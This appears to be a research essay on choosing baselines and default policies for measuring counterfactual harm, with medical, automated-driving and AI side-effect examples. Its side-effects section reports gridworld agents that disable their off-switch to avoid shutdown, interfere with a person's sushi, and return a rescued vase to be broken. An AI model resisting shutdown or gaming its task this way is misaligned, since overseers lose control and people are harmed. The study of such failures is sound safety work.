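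The two drugs from the treatment example raise a similar problem. Both save 80% of patients, so average performance gives no reason to choose one over the other as the default. An analyst might choose treatment 1 because treatment 2 can kill. The 16 patients in 100 who die on treatment 2 but would have lived on treatment 1 then count as harmed. The 16 who die on treatment 1 but would have lived on treatment 2 do not, because harm is measured only against treatment 1. This asymmetry is reasonable if the worry is overtreatment, but less so if patients are more likely to suffer from undertreatment.

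The paper's section 3.3 replaces the fixed reference action with a reference policy, π⁰. If HR(x; a, a′) is the share of people in state x who do worse under action a than under a′, then the harm rate of a new policy π in state x is

HR(x; π, π⁰) = HR(x; π(x), π⁰(x))

This measure compares the action a policy would take in a given state with the action the default policy π⁰ would take there. A default policy is more flexible than a fixed default action because it can assign surgery to some patients and medication to others. Any workable policy can serve as π⁰, including existing practice or a guideline.

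If π⁰ names one action per state, an analyst cannot use this definition to find a policy that is safer than π⁰, although the paper, taken literally, says this is possible. The harm rate of such a π⁰ relative to itself is zero, and no policy can have a lower one. To show that a new policy is safer, the analyst needs another baseline against which both policies can have harm, such as the fixed reference action from earlier in the paper.

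### A model driver as the comparator

Regulators of automated vehicles face the same choice and have made one comparator official. UN Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane keeping systems, which take over the driving on highways. According to GlobalAutoRegs' revision history, *UN R157*, the regulation entered into force on 22 January 2021 and initially applied to speeds of up to 60 km/h. The limit has since risen to 130 km/h, according to *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023).

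Under the regulation, a system must not cause any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. A collision counts as preventable if "a competent and careful human driver" would have prevented it, according to the text reproduced on the legal research site Lexploria. Where the detailed rules don't specify what to do, the system must keep the risks at least as low as this driver could.

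Another approach is to set a maximum accident rate, as EU Regulation 2022/1426 does. *The Application of Driver Models* points out that it is difficult to prove that a system meets such a target in all the conditions it may drive in. A model driver avoids this difficulty because engineers can run it in a simulation of any situation. If the model driver avoids the crash, they class the crash as preventable, and a system that crashes in the same situation has done worse than the model driver. This resembles calculating a counterfactual outcome, because the surrounding traffic stays the same, as a patient's noise values do, and only the driver changes.

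The regulation applies the method to three situations. In a cut-in, a car from the next lane moves in front of the vehicle. In a cut-out, the car ahead changes lanes and reveals a slower or stationary one. In the remaining situation, the car ahead brakes unexpectedly. Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, list the parameters of the "competent and careful" driver for cut-ins:

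| What the model driver does | Value |
|---|---|
| Ignores sideways drift by the other car | up to 0.375 m either side of its lane's centre |
| Takes time to perceive the risk | 0.4 s |
| Takes further time before braking | 0.75 s |
| Brakes only if a collision is close enough | less than 2 s away |
| Brakes at a fixed strength | 7.6 m/s², reached after 0.6 s |

These numbers determine which crashes count as preventable. Suppose the model driver is going 10 m/s faster than a car in the next lane when that car drifts more than 0.375 m from the centre of its lane and keeps moving towards hers. The gap between them shrinks by 11.5 m in the 1.15 seconds before she brakes, and by about another 9.5 m while she slows to the other car's speed. She therefore avoids the crash if the car was at least 21 m ahead when it crossed the 0.375 m threshold. If she reacted half a second more slowly, she would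 need 26 m. If an automated system crashes after a car cuts in 23 m ahead, the crash counts as preventable under the first standard but not under the second.

Olleja and colleagues note that the regulation gives no sources or reasons for these values, although a 2022 document by the Japanese car manufacturers' association provides some background. The regulation also offers an alternative, the Fuzzy Safety Model, which responds in proportion to the threat. Its braking increases gently with the risk, up to 4 m/s², before a crash is imminent, and can reach 6 m/s² once one is. Both models can only brake, so a crash that a human would avoid by swerving counts as unpreventable under either.

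Olleja and colleagues tested whether the models drive like competent and careful people by running them in 38 real cut-ins. The cut-ins came from an American study that recorded the everyday driving of more than 3,000 volunteers over two years. All 38 were near-crashes in which the human driver braked in time. The researchers reconstructed both vehicles' movements, removed the human driver's braking, and kept the car at constant speed from that point until each model started braking and took over.

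The competent and careful driver model generally braked later than the humans had, and it crashed in three of the 38 events. The Fuzzy Safety Model generally braked much earlier than the humans, possibly because it was too sensitive to small sideways movements. Olleja and colleagues conclude that the first model is less careful than its name suggests, that the second is too careful, and that regulators should improve both substantially.

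The sample somewhat favours the humans, since it includes only events in which they avoided a crash. This probably doesn't explain the result, because only 3 of the 685 events the researchers sampled from were crashes. They also excluded distracted drivers and those who reacted by steering, so the comparison is with attentive people who braked. The sample covers only cut-ins, and 38 events are too few to estimate how often the model would crash on the road. But the model's three crashes still show the danger of a weak comparator. With the competent and careful driver as the reference, they would count as unpreventable, though ordinary drivers prevented all three.

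The choice of scenarios matters as well as the choice of driver. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) examined how engineers describe a traffic situation in numbers before simulating it, and found that the effect of this description on the results varies with the type of scenario, the driver model and the test criteria. An approval based on a model driver therefore depends on all of these.

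Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, compares its system with its own model, NIEON, which represents an unimpaired driver who always has her eyes on the conflict. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) makes this comparison for collisions and for collisions that cause injury. The model's response times come from a statistical fit to human drivers who were looking at the road. In this fit, response time rises in a straight line with the time the conflict takes to develop. Shifting the line up or down makes the model driver slower or faster, which is roughly like choosing a different percentile of the human population.

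The shift gives Waymo an explicit way to set how strict the test is, whereas the UN regulation uses fixed numbers without published reasons. It also lets Waymo decide how quickly the reference driver reacts in a test of its own system. The paper ties this setting to a minimum level of acceptable risk, but an outside assessor would still want to know whether Waymo chose it before or after seeing how its system performed.

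### Four tests for a default

A proposed default should first be something the agent could have done. The best option for each patient fails this test because the doctor can't identify it. An ordinary treatment can fail too. If a clinic has no supply of treatment 1, making that drug the default assigns a doctor there an expected harm of 0.3 for each untreated patient, even though she couldn't have given them the drug. Whoever funds the clinic might fairly be blamed for that harm, but the doctor shouldn't be. The HIV application in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* has a subtler problem of this kind. Its reference action merges three combinations of base drugs and two categories of an additional drug, so it could stand for up to six treatments. A doctor can't prescribe the whole group, and a patient might have fared differently on each treatment in it.

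In a sequential decision problem, the default must also specify an action in every state the agent reaches. "Give treatment 1" is clear for a newly diagnosed patient, but it may be meaningless for one who has already finished a course of it, or dangerous for one taking a drug that interacts with it. Guidelines often don't cover unusual patients, and an agent with an unusual policy is likely to produce such patients. Hard braking meets the requirement because a vehicle can attempt it in any state. The UN regulation's driver models meet it only partly, because they cover three situations and include no steering response.

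A default policy scores zero harm against itself even if it is dangerous, so someone should measure it against a second baseline before adopting it. In the table, for example, treatment 2 has a harm of 0.1 relative to no treatment and 0.16 relative to treatment 1. The discovery rate that Vaskov and colleagues report is a similar check, since it identifies situations in which braking leads to an avoidable violation. How much it matters if a default fails such a check depends on what the default is for. No treatment is a deadly policy for this disease, so it would be a bad default for a program that chooses treatments and has to keep measured harm at zero, but it is still a good reference for describing a drug's side effects.

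The default policy also has to match the question being asked, and a single case can raise several questions. Richens and colleagues describe a doctor who follows the guidelines and gives treatment 2 to a patient, who dies of an allergic reaction. If the default is to follow the guidelines, the harm is zero, which is relevant to whether the doctor should face discipline. If the default is no treatment, the harm is 0.5. Richens and colleagues choose this figure because they take the question to be about the drug. A committee deciding whether the guidelines should switch to treatment 1 would use that treatment as the default. The harm would then be 0.8, the chance that an allergic patient would have survived on treatment 1.

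## Deciding when the comparison starts and how far it runs

A default policy specifies an action for every state, but it doesn't determine how to compare the policy with a sequence of decisions. A whole-course comparison measures what happened against what would have happened if the agent had followed the default from the first step. A step-by-step comparison starts afresh at each state the agent actually reaches and compares the agent's action with what the default would have done there. The analyst also has to decide how much of the future to count and what to assume about the agent's behavior after the step being examined. These choices can change the measured harm as much as the choice of default can.

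### A drug that causes dependence

Suppose a drug helps a patient at first, but her body comes to depend on it. In the first period she gets a reward of 1 with the drug and 0 without it. In the second period she gets 6 if she continues, 2 if she stops, and 8 if she never started. The default is no drug in either period. Her doctor starts the drug and continues it.

Over the whole course the patient gets 1 + 6 = 7. Under the default she would have got 0 + 8 = 8, so the harm is 1.

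Comparing one reward at a time gives a different answer: no harm in either period. In the first period she gets 1 instead of 0. In the second she is already dependent, so the default action means stopping, which would give her 2 instead of the 6 she gets. This method leaves out the 8 she would have had by following the default from the start, because the second comparison begins from a state that the default would not have produced.

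A doctor who starts the drug and then stops it does even better on this measure. Her patient gets 3 in total, 5 less than under the default, but the measured harm is still zero because stopping is the default action. Once the patient is dependent, even poor care counts as a benefit if it is worth more than 2.

When a patient takes steroids for a long time, her adrenal glands make less cortisol, and stopping suddenly can cause a life-threatening shortage. Doctors therefore usually lower the dose gradually. "No steroids" is a reasonable default for someone who has never taken them, but it is dangerous after a year of treatment.

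### What the published formulas compare

The sequential formula from Richens and colleagues compares the reward *R* of a single step with the reward the default action would have earned from the same state, so it gives zero harm in the drug example.

Richens and colleagues then place this harm term in a learning equation that adds up rewards and harms over time. Adding up the steps doesn't supply the missing comparison, because each harm term still covers only one step. An agent using the equation may well avoid the drug, since a total reward of 7 is less than 8, but the harm penalty doesn't affect that decision, however heavily the equation weights it. A modeller could repair the formula by letting *R* stand for the value of everything that follows a step, but she would then have to specify which policy the agent follows afterwards, because the formula doesn't.

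*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* also compares outcomes at a single time, then adds up the harm rates over the states that the new policy visits. This leaves nothing out in the paper's four-patient example, because every patient moves to the same second state whichever treatment she gets.

Its linear simulation is different, because treatment there changes the next state. Leaving out the noise, a person in state *x* has an outcome of 0.3 + 0.4*x* without treatment and 0.3 − 0.2*x* with it. Her next state is 0.8*x* − 0.2, plus 0.3 if she had treatment. Take someone at *x* = 0.1:

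| | Outcome now | Next state | Next outcome, if untreated then | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment now | 0.34 | −0.12 | 0.252 | 0.592 |
| Treatment now | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.372 | 0.652 |

Treatment lowers her reward by 0.06 now and raises it by 0.12 later. The one-step comparison counts the first change as a harm of 0.06, although over the two periods she is better off than she would have been without treatment. So comparing one reward at a time can lead us to find harm where there is none, as well as to miss real harm.

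Vaskov and colleagues look further ahead. At each state *s_t* that a vehicle reaches, they compare the worst safety violation on its actual course with the worst one that would have followed if the default policy had taken over at that point:

H(s_t) = E[ max{ 0, W − max{ 0, E[W̄] } } ]

Here *W* is the worst violation after step *t* under the learned policy and *W̄* is the worst under the default, with later violations discounted. The inner average is over the noise values still possible given what happened. Vaskov and colleagues take the largest discounted harm over the episode and require its average to be zero.

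Driving comparisons need a longer horizon because a vehicle can lose its last chance to avoid a crash several steps before it crashes. Suppose a truck is moving at 20 m/s towards a wall 30 m away and can brake at 8 m/s², so it needs 25 m to stop. If it carries on for half a second, the wall is 20 m away and the truck can no longer avoid it by braking. A comparison that covers only this half second shows no harm, because the truck doesn't reach the wall in that time whether it brakes or not. A longer comparison from the same starting point shows that braking would have stopped the truck 5 m short of the wall, so the entire crash counts as harm.

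Vaskov and colleagues list two differences between their definition and the earlier one. Theirs uses a longer horizon, and it cuts off the default's violation at zero, so a vehicle doesn't have to match the default's safety margin. If the default would have cleared an obstacle by 2 m and the learned policy clears it by 0.5 m, there is no harm under their definition.

The two formulas also average in a different order, which Vaskov and colleagues don't mention. Richens and colleagues apply the cut-off at zero to each outcome the default might have produced, and then average. Vaskov and colleagues average the default's violations first, and then apply the cut-off. Suppose a vehicle has a violation of severity 1, and braking, the default, would have led to a severity of 0 or 2 with equal probability. The first order gives a harm of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5, and the second gives max{0, 1 − 1}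 = 0. The two agree when the modeller knows the noise values, as Vaskov and colleagues do in their simulations, but outside a simulator their formula could understate harm.

They also considered a comparison that starts only at the first step, which would require the learned policy's average violation to be no worse than the default's. They rejected it because averaging over starting positions can hide avoidable violations. If a truck's default policy fails from 22 of 100 starting positions, the learned policy could fail equally badly from a different 22 and still pass. A whole-course comparison would catch those failures if it treated each starting position separately and used the same noise values for both policies.

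### What the agent does next

In the formula from Vaskov and colleagues, the actual course continues under the agent's own policy. We can apply their timing to the drug example if we add up rewards instead of taking the worst violation. From the first period onward, the patient gets 7 and would have got 8, a harm of 1. From the second period onward, she gets 6 and would have got 2, so there is no harm. The largest harm is 1, the same as for the whole course.

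This method can assign harm to a step at which the agent did nothing wrong. Suppose a doctor follows the default in the first period and makes a mistake in the second that does 3 units of harm. The comparison from the first period gives a harm of 3, because it includes everything she did later. The comparison from the second period also gives 3, so adding the two would count one mistake twice. Double counting doesn't matter for a rule that requires zero harm, but it would distort a total that someone wanted to report or weigh against benefits.

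We can isolate a single action by assuming that the agent returns to the default straight afterwards. Starting the drug and then stopping gives 1 + 2 = 3, against 8 for never starting, so starting does a harm of 5. Continuing gives 6, against 2 for stopping, so it does no harm. The total harm is 5, although the patient ends up only 1 worse off, because the doctor is answerable for the withdrawal as soon as she starts the drug. Continuing then has a benefit of 4 because it spares the patient that withdrawal. Harm minus benefit is 5 − 4 = 1, as in the whole-course comparison.

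The match is no accident. Let *D(s)* be the total reward from following the default from state *s* onward. Taking an action with reward *r_t* and then returning to the default costs the person

D(s_t) − [ r_t + D(s_{t+1}) ]

relative to following the default at once. When we add this up over all steps, every *D* except the first cancels, which leaves D(s₀) minus the total actual reward. That is the whole-course difference, provided that the noise values stay the same throughout and nobody discounts later rewards. The result extends the equation linking harm, benefit and expected utility to sequences.

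The values 5 and 1 differ because of the cut-off at zero. The cut-off also means that whole-course harm is at most the largest harm measured by running the default onward from each state, which is at most the sum of the single-action harms. The harm measured by comparing one reward at a time has no fixed place in this order.

A better default also removes most of the disagreement. Suppose the guideline is never to start the drug but to continue it in patients who already depend on it. Under this default, starting the drug causes a harm of 8 − (1 + 6) = 1, and continuing it causes none. A doctor who starts the drug and then stops it causes a harm of 1 by starting and 4 by stopping, for a total of 5, which is what her patient loses over the whole course. A step-by-step comparison therefore depends heavily on what the default prescribes in states that the default would never lead to.

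### An operation followed by a careless prescription

The whole-course comparison can also miss harm when an earlier benefit outweighs it. Suppose an operation raises a patient's health from 0 to 10, and a careless prescription then lowers it to 7. The default is to do nothing at either point, which would have left her at 0. Over the whole course she is 7 better off than under the default, so the measured harm is 0. A step-by-step comparison measures the prescription against no prescription after the operation. Her health is 7 instead of 10, so the measured harm is 3.

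The table compares the methods on both examples. The last two columns use the change in health as the reward, and the final column also assumes that each action has the same effect whether it comes first or second.

| Method | Starts the drug, then continues | Starts the drug, then stops | Operation, then prescription | Prescription, then operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole course | 1 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
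| One reward at a time | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Default run onward from each state, largest harm | 1 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| One action followed by the default, total harm | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 |

Running the default onward from each state handles the first three cases but not the last. When the prescription comes first, the later operation more than makes up for it, and the harm disappears. The patient has had the same two treatments and ends at the same level of health, so it is hard to see why the order should matter.

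The useful answer depends on the question. A hospital deciding whether to offer the whole package of care would want to know that patients gain 7. A patient complaining about the prescription can object to a loss of 3, regardless of how much the surgeon helped her.

If a surgeon performed the operation and another doctor wrote the prescription, the comparison for the second doctor naturally starts after the operation. A whole-course comparison of her decisions alone gives a harm of 3, which the benefit of the surgeon's work can't offset. When a single agent makes both decisions, there is no handover to mark the start, so its designers have to decide whether the benefit of its earlier decisions can offset later harm.

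### The same choice in research on side effects

AI safety researchers have tested different starting points experimentally, in work on side effects. A side effect is an unnecessary change that an agent causes while pursuing its task, such as breaking a vase as it carries a box across a room. The researchers give the agent a penalty that grows with the difference between the current state and a baseline state. They have used three main baselines:

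| Baseline | What the current state is compared with | Nearest counterpart for harm |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | How things were when the agent began | Whether the person is worse off than before |
| Inaction | How things would be if the agent had never acted | Whole-course comparison |
| Stepwise inaction | How things would be if the agent had skipped its latest action | Step-by-step comparison |

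Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, a paper they later revised, tested all three in gridworlds, which are small simulated environments made of squares. Their own measure of difference, relative reachability, is

d(s; s′) = average over all states x of max{ 0, R(s′; x) − R(s; x) }

where *s* is the current state, *s′* is the baseline state and *R(s; x)* is how easily the agent can reach *x* from *s*. The penalty therefore grows as the agent closes off options that it would have had in the baseline state.

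In one test, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi toward a hungry person, who eats it if it reaches the end. The agent earns a reward for reaching a goal square, and it can get there just as quickly without touching the dish. With the starting-state baseline and relative reachability, the agent took the sushi off the belt. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so the agent avoided a penalty by stopping the person from eating it. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference. Both inaction baselines prevented it, because the person would have eaten the sushi if the agent had done nothing.

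In another test, the belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. With the inaction baseline, many versions of the agent took the vase off, collected the reward and put the vase back on the belt to break. This behaviour, called offsetting, arises because the baseline is what happens if the agent never acts. The vase breaks in that case, so the agent is penalized for as long as the vase stays intact. None of the agents with the stepwise baseline did this, because they were penalized only once for moving the vase.

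Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced the stepwise baseline to prevent offsetting. Their penalty, attainable utility preservation, uses a set of other goals that the agent might have had:

penalty(s, a) = Σ | Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅) |

*Q_i(s, a)* is how well the agent could pursue goal *i* after taking action *a*, and ∅ means doing nothing. Gains count as well as losses. The goals can be random, and in one test five such goals were enough to stop the agent from causing the side effect.

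Turner and colleagues tested variants of the penalty in five gridworlds. The agent had to avoid pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its own off-switch, returning a rescued vase to a conveyor belt, and blocking a pallet on its way to a person.

| Version of the penalty | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stepwise inaction | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
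| Inaction | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| Starting state | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| Stepwise inaction, losses only | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |

The two groups agree that the starting-state baseline can lead to interference and that the inaction baseline can lead to offsetting. Their results differ on the off-switch. Krakovna and colleagues report that the agent left the switch alone under every penalty that used the starting-state baseline, probably because disabling the switch is irreversible. Both groups used environments that provoke particular failures, so their results show that these failures can happen but are weak evidence of how often they would happen elsewhere.

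### Delayed effects and the open door

The stepwise baseline can miss delayed effects. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact one step later. By the time it hits the ground, doing nothing would no longer save it, so the baseline also includes the vase breaking.

Turner and colleagues illustrate the problem with an agent that shuts down unless it disables its off-switch within the first two steps. Its only auxiliary goal is to stay on. If it disables the switch at the first step, the penalty is just 1, because after doing nothing for one step it could still disable the switch at the next. Comparing disabling the switch with actually being shut down would give a penalty of 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. This is 250 for the value used in their experiments, 0.996. The penalties differ because attainable utility is calculated as if the agent will pursue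 the auxiliary goal as well as it can after the step in question.

Their remedy is an inaction rollout. They use a model to predict what happens if the agent takes the action and then does nothing, and compare that with what happens if it does nothing throughout. In the drug example, the first case is one action followed by the default. The stepwise agent in the table used rollouts that ended at the ninth time step. A version without rollouts failed the off-switch test.

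A rollout has to be long enough to include the effect. Turner and colleagues found that its length made no difference as long as the relevant events fell within it. Krakovna and colleagues instead compare the two rollouts at every future step, giving later steps less weight, so that they don't miss effects that occur after a fixed cut-off.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, found a problem that rollouts don't solve. An agent has to leave a house to go to the store. Once it opens the door, the wind will knock over a vase inside unless the agent closes the door again. The rollout predicts this, so the agent receives the penalty for the broken vase when it opens the door. After that, the default is to leave the door open, and closing it wouldn't cancel the earlier penalty. The agent therefore has no incentive to close the door, and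 the vase breaks.

The drug example has the same structure. When the comparison covers one action followed by the default, the doctor's harm is 5 as soon as she starts the drug, and it stays at 5 whether she continues or stops. If she cared only about limiting harm, she would have no reason to spare her patient the withdrawal. A whole-course comparison gives her a reason to continue, because continuing reduces the harm from 5 to 1.

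Krakovna and colleagues therefore recommend running the default from the beginning, although their earlier paper favoured the stepwise baseline. This brings back offsetting, which they argue is sometimes desirable. Closing the door undoes a side effect, but putting the vase back on the belt undoes the task itself. They suggest using the task reward to distinguish the two cases. If the agent earns its reward for every moment the vase is intact, rather than once for lifting it off the belt, it has no reason to put the vase back.

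Their experiments compare agents rewarded for keeping future tasks achievable, with and without a default policy that filters out tasks the agent could not have achieved anyway. In the sushi restaurant, the agent without the filter interfered in every episode, and the agent with it never did. When a small neural network approximated the reward, they interfered at rates of 0.64 and 0.05 per episode, respectively. In the other environments, which tested for side effects, the filter made no difference. None of the agents used the stepwise baseline, so these results don't test it, and the case against it depends on the door example.

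### When the environment is random

Krakovna and colleagues prove that their filtered reward never gives an agent a reason to interfere in a deterministic environment. Suppose a future task is *n* steps away for the agent and *n′* steps away for an imaginary agent that has followed the default. The reward for that task is γ raised to the larger of the two numbers, where γ is less than 1. The agent therefore can't get more than γ to the power of *n′*, which it gets by following the default.

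In a random environment, the proof fails if the real and imaginary agents face different random outcomes. Krakovna and colleagues describe a person who comes into a room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time, while the agent's default is to do nothing. If the imaginary agent's run is sampled separately, then in 0.1 × 0.9 = 9% of cases the real vase is broken and the imaginary one is intact. In those cases, an agent that did nothing appears to have caused damage, so it could improve its score by getting in the person's way. Averaging over the imaginary runs doesn't help, because a broken vase is then always compared with an average of 0.9 intact vases and still counts as damage.

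The 2020 paper proposes using the same random events on both sides of the comparison, so that the agent leaves the person alone in the 10% of cases and is still responsible for the vase in the other 90%. The authors don't know how to do this outside a simulator. Their proposal imposes the same requirement as keeping a patient's noise values fixed, and drawing new random events would be the same mistake as tossing a second coin for a random default. A structural causal model defines the correct comparison, but estimating those noise values from data is a separate problem.

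### Which failures affect a measure of harm

Side-effect penalties measure changes to an agent's options, while harm relative to a default measures losses to a person. Some of the failures of side-effect penalties therefore don't occur when we measure harm instead.

Measuring harm mostly removes the incentive to interfere. Eating the sushi leaves the person better off, so the agent has no reason to take it away. The starting state would still be a poor baseline in medicine, because the progress of the disease would count as harm done by the doctor.

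Offsetting takes a different form under a one-sided harm measure. Suppose an intact vase is worth 1 to its owner and the default leaves it broken. A penalty on any difference from the default is 1 if the agent saves the vase and 0 if the agent then breaks it, so the agent has an incentive to undo its good work. A one-sided harm measure is 0 in both cases, which removes that incentive. But when the comparison covers the whole course of events, the measure also gives the agent no reason not to break the vase. The agent can lose everything it has gained for the person without the measured harm rising above zero, as in the careless prescription.

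This works only if the harm measure is one-sided about the person's overall welfare. Relative reachability is also one-sided, but it applies the cut-off to each state separately. With discounting, it still made agents put the vase back, presumably because rescuing the vase lengthens the route to states where the vase is broken, and the penalty counts each longer route as a loss.

Delayed effects carry over in full, as the drug and truck examples show, and so do the problems of a bad default. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent driving on a winding road receives no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because doing nothing would have led to a crash. A whole-course comparison would be no stricter, because under the default, the car would have left the road at the first bend.

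In the off-switch experiment, agents that counted only losses disabled the switch because staying on gave them more options than shutting down. Turner and colleagues count gains as well as losses for this reason. A one-sided harm measure likewise does not penalize an agent for avoiding shutdown unless someone is worse off because of it. But counting gains also discourages changes that people want.

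### Work since 2025

Recent papers continue to use step-by-step comparisons. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination and Theory of Mind* (2025) adopts stepwise inaction for the reasons Turner and colleagues gave, because it doesn't penalise one action repeatedly and doing nothing incurs no penalty. However, the paper's penalty counts only negative effects, which brings it close to a step-by-step measure of harm but gives up the protection against shutdown avoidance that came from counting gains too.

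*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) starts from attainable utility preservation, with a single baseline action, and adjusts the weight of the penalty while the agent is running. The aim is a guarantee on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. Adjusting the weight addresses the problem of choosing it in advance, but no weight can make up for an effect the comparison leaves out, because that effect adds nothing to the penalty.

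*Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) defines which of a software agent's actions have side effects. Its examples include payments, emails and code deployment. An action has side effects if, compared with doing nothing, it changes the probabilities of what happens next in a designated external system, and the agent can't freely and instantly reverse the change. This is a sensible way to pick out actions for closer scrutiny, but it is weaker than a harm comparison because it covers only one step and compares probabilities instead of individual outcomes. If treatment 1 were the null action, switching every patient to treatment 2 would leave the survival rate at 80%, so the test would show no change in survival, even though 16 in 100 patients would die who would otherwise have lived.

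*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) separates two uses of a baseline. The side-effects literature uses one to measure how much an agent has changed its environment, whereas the paper needs a reference value for judging how well the agent has performed. It cites Vanessa Kosoy's proposal for agents that can hand any decision to a human, in which the reference value is the expected performance of an agent that always does so. This is a whole-course baseline with delegation as the default policy. Because it is an average, it can show that an agent does worse than the human overall, but not whom the agent has harmed.

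## Estimating what the default policy would have produced

Every comparison in the previous section used an outcome that nobody observed. The examples supplied its value, but in practice an analyst has to estimate it. This is difficult because many structural causal models can fit the same data and still imply different outcomes under the default policy.

### Three steps, repeated over time

The analyst infers the noise values from what happened, replaces the agent's actions with the default's, and runs the model again with the inferred noise. The computer scientist Judea Pearl calls these three steps abduction, action and prediction. *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) applies them to whole courses of treatment.

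Suppose a drug controls a chronic disease but weakens the immune system. In any month, a patient who is well and on the drug falls ill if she is exposed to an infection (probability 0.2). A patient who is well and off the drug falls ill if the disease flares up (probability 0.5). A patient who is ill recovers the following month with probability 0.6, and whether she recovers depends on a hidden factor that the drug doesn't affect. All these events are independent, and each month in good health is worth 1.

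The default policy is never to give the drug. One patient takes the drug for two months. She falls ill in the first month and is still ill in the second, so her total is 0.

1. **Infer the noise.** She must have met an infection in the first month, and the hidden factor must have prevented her recovery in the second. Her history gives no information about flare-ups, so their probability stays at 0.5 in each month.
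2. **Switch to the default.** She gets no drug in either month.
3. **Simulate.** Her two months could have gone in three ways:

| First month, untreated | Second month, untreated | Probability | Healthy months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls ill | Stays ill | 0.5 | 0 |
| Stays well | Falls ill | 0.25 | 1 |
| Stays well | Stays well | 0.25 | 2 |

The harm is 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 = 0.75.

In the first row she stays ill because the simulation reuses the hidden factor from her actual second month. If the analyst redrew that factor, she would recover in 60% of those cases, and the harm would rise by 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, from 0.75 to 1.05. The extra 0.3 would be due to bad luck, not the drug.

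In the other two rows, the simulated patient is well at the start of the second month, while the real patient was ill. The real patient's second month gives no evidence about what happens next in the simulation, so the calculation uses the general probability of a flare-up. The longer the simulated and real courses have differed, the less a counterfactual outcome usually depends on evidence about this particular patient.

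Vaskov and colleagues simulate the default from a state their vehicle has reached, using the noise from the actual course for a set number of steps. For later steps, they use a learned estimate of the default's average performance. Another setting controls the weight of the replay relative to the learned average, which assumes fresh noise. They compare this setting to a "stability parameter" from earlier work on counterfactuals, which mixes observed noise with random noise. In the drug example, an even mixture would give a harm of 0.90, halfway between 0.75 and 1.05.

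### Why the noise has to stay the same

Redrawing the noise can produce a positive estimate of harm even when the agent follows the default. In the treatment example, an untreated patient with the disease dies with probability 0.5. If the default is also no treatment and the analyst draws new noise to simulate it, she lives in the second run with probability 0.5, so the expected harm is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. It should be zero, because the two courses of action are identical.

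The same procedure gives each drug a harm of 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. Leaving patients untreated would then look more harmful than giving them either drug, even though harm is measured relative to no treatment.

Counterfactual independence also gives each drug a harm of 0.1, but it keeps the default's harm at zero, because Richens and colleagues define it so that the same action always produces the same outcome for the same patient.

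### What a perfect trial leaves open

Suppose a randomised trial is so large that its survival rates are exact: 50% without treatment and 80% with either drug. Let *q* be the share of patients who would live untreated but die on the drug. This is the drug's expected harm when survival is worth 1. The trial fixes the row and column totals of the following table, so *q* determines every cell:

| | Dies on the drug | Lives on the drug | Total |
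|---|---|---|---|
| Lives untreated | *q* | 0.5 − *q* | 0.5 |
| Dies untreated | 0.2 − *q* | 0.3 + *q* | 0.5 |
| Total | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 |

No cell can be negative, so *q* must lie between 0 and 0.2. Every value in that range gives a valid table with the same totals, so the trial can't rule any of them out. In general, if *p₀* and *p₁* are the survival rates without and with treatment, then

max{0, p₀ − p₁} ≤ expected harm ≤ min{p₀, 1 − p₁}

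The true values in the patient model are 0 for treatment 1 and 0.1 for treatment 2. Both treatments have the same survival rate, so the range is 0 to 0.2 for both, and enrolling more patients would not distinguish them.

We can learn even less from the trial about a particular death. If a patient dies on the drug, the probability that she would have lived untreated is *q*/0.2, which can be anything from 0 to 1. Richens and colleagues give the correct upper limit for the average, but their limit for an individual death inverts a ratio. For a death on treatment 2, it would cap the harm at 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, although their own model gives 0.5. The corrected ratio is 0.5/0.2, which is greater than 1 and so sets no useful limit.

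Some counterfactual quantities don't depend on *q*. Benefit minus harm is (0.3 + *q*) − *q* = 0.3, whatever *q* is. To see which quantities have this property, let *L* be a loss that depends on both outcomes, with *L(1, 0)* the loss for someone who would live untreated and die on the drug. Raising *q* by a small amount adds that amount to two cells of the table and takes it from the other two. The average loss stays the same only if

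L(1, 0) + L(0, 1) = L(1, 1) + L(0, 0)

This holds when the loss is a sum of one term for each outcome. It fails for harm, because L(1, 0) is 1 and the other values of L are 0. Koch and Imai (2025) prove more generally, in *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss*, that when treatment is as good as random among patients with the same recorded characteristics, data identify the average loss if and only if the loss is additive in this sense. An agent that gives harm more weight than an equal benefit has a loss that is not additive, so it needs more than trial data to estimate its average loss.

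### Narrower ranges from patient records

Trials usually record more than survival, and characteristics measured before treatment can narrow the range. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, derives the narrowest limits that such data allow. The analyst applies the limits above within each group of patients who share the same recorded characteristics, then averages over the groups:

average of max{0, p₀(x) − p₁(x)} ≤ expected harm ≤ average of min{p₀(x), 1 − p₁(x)}

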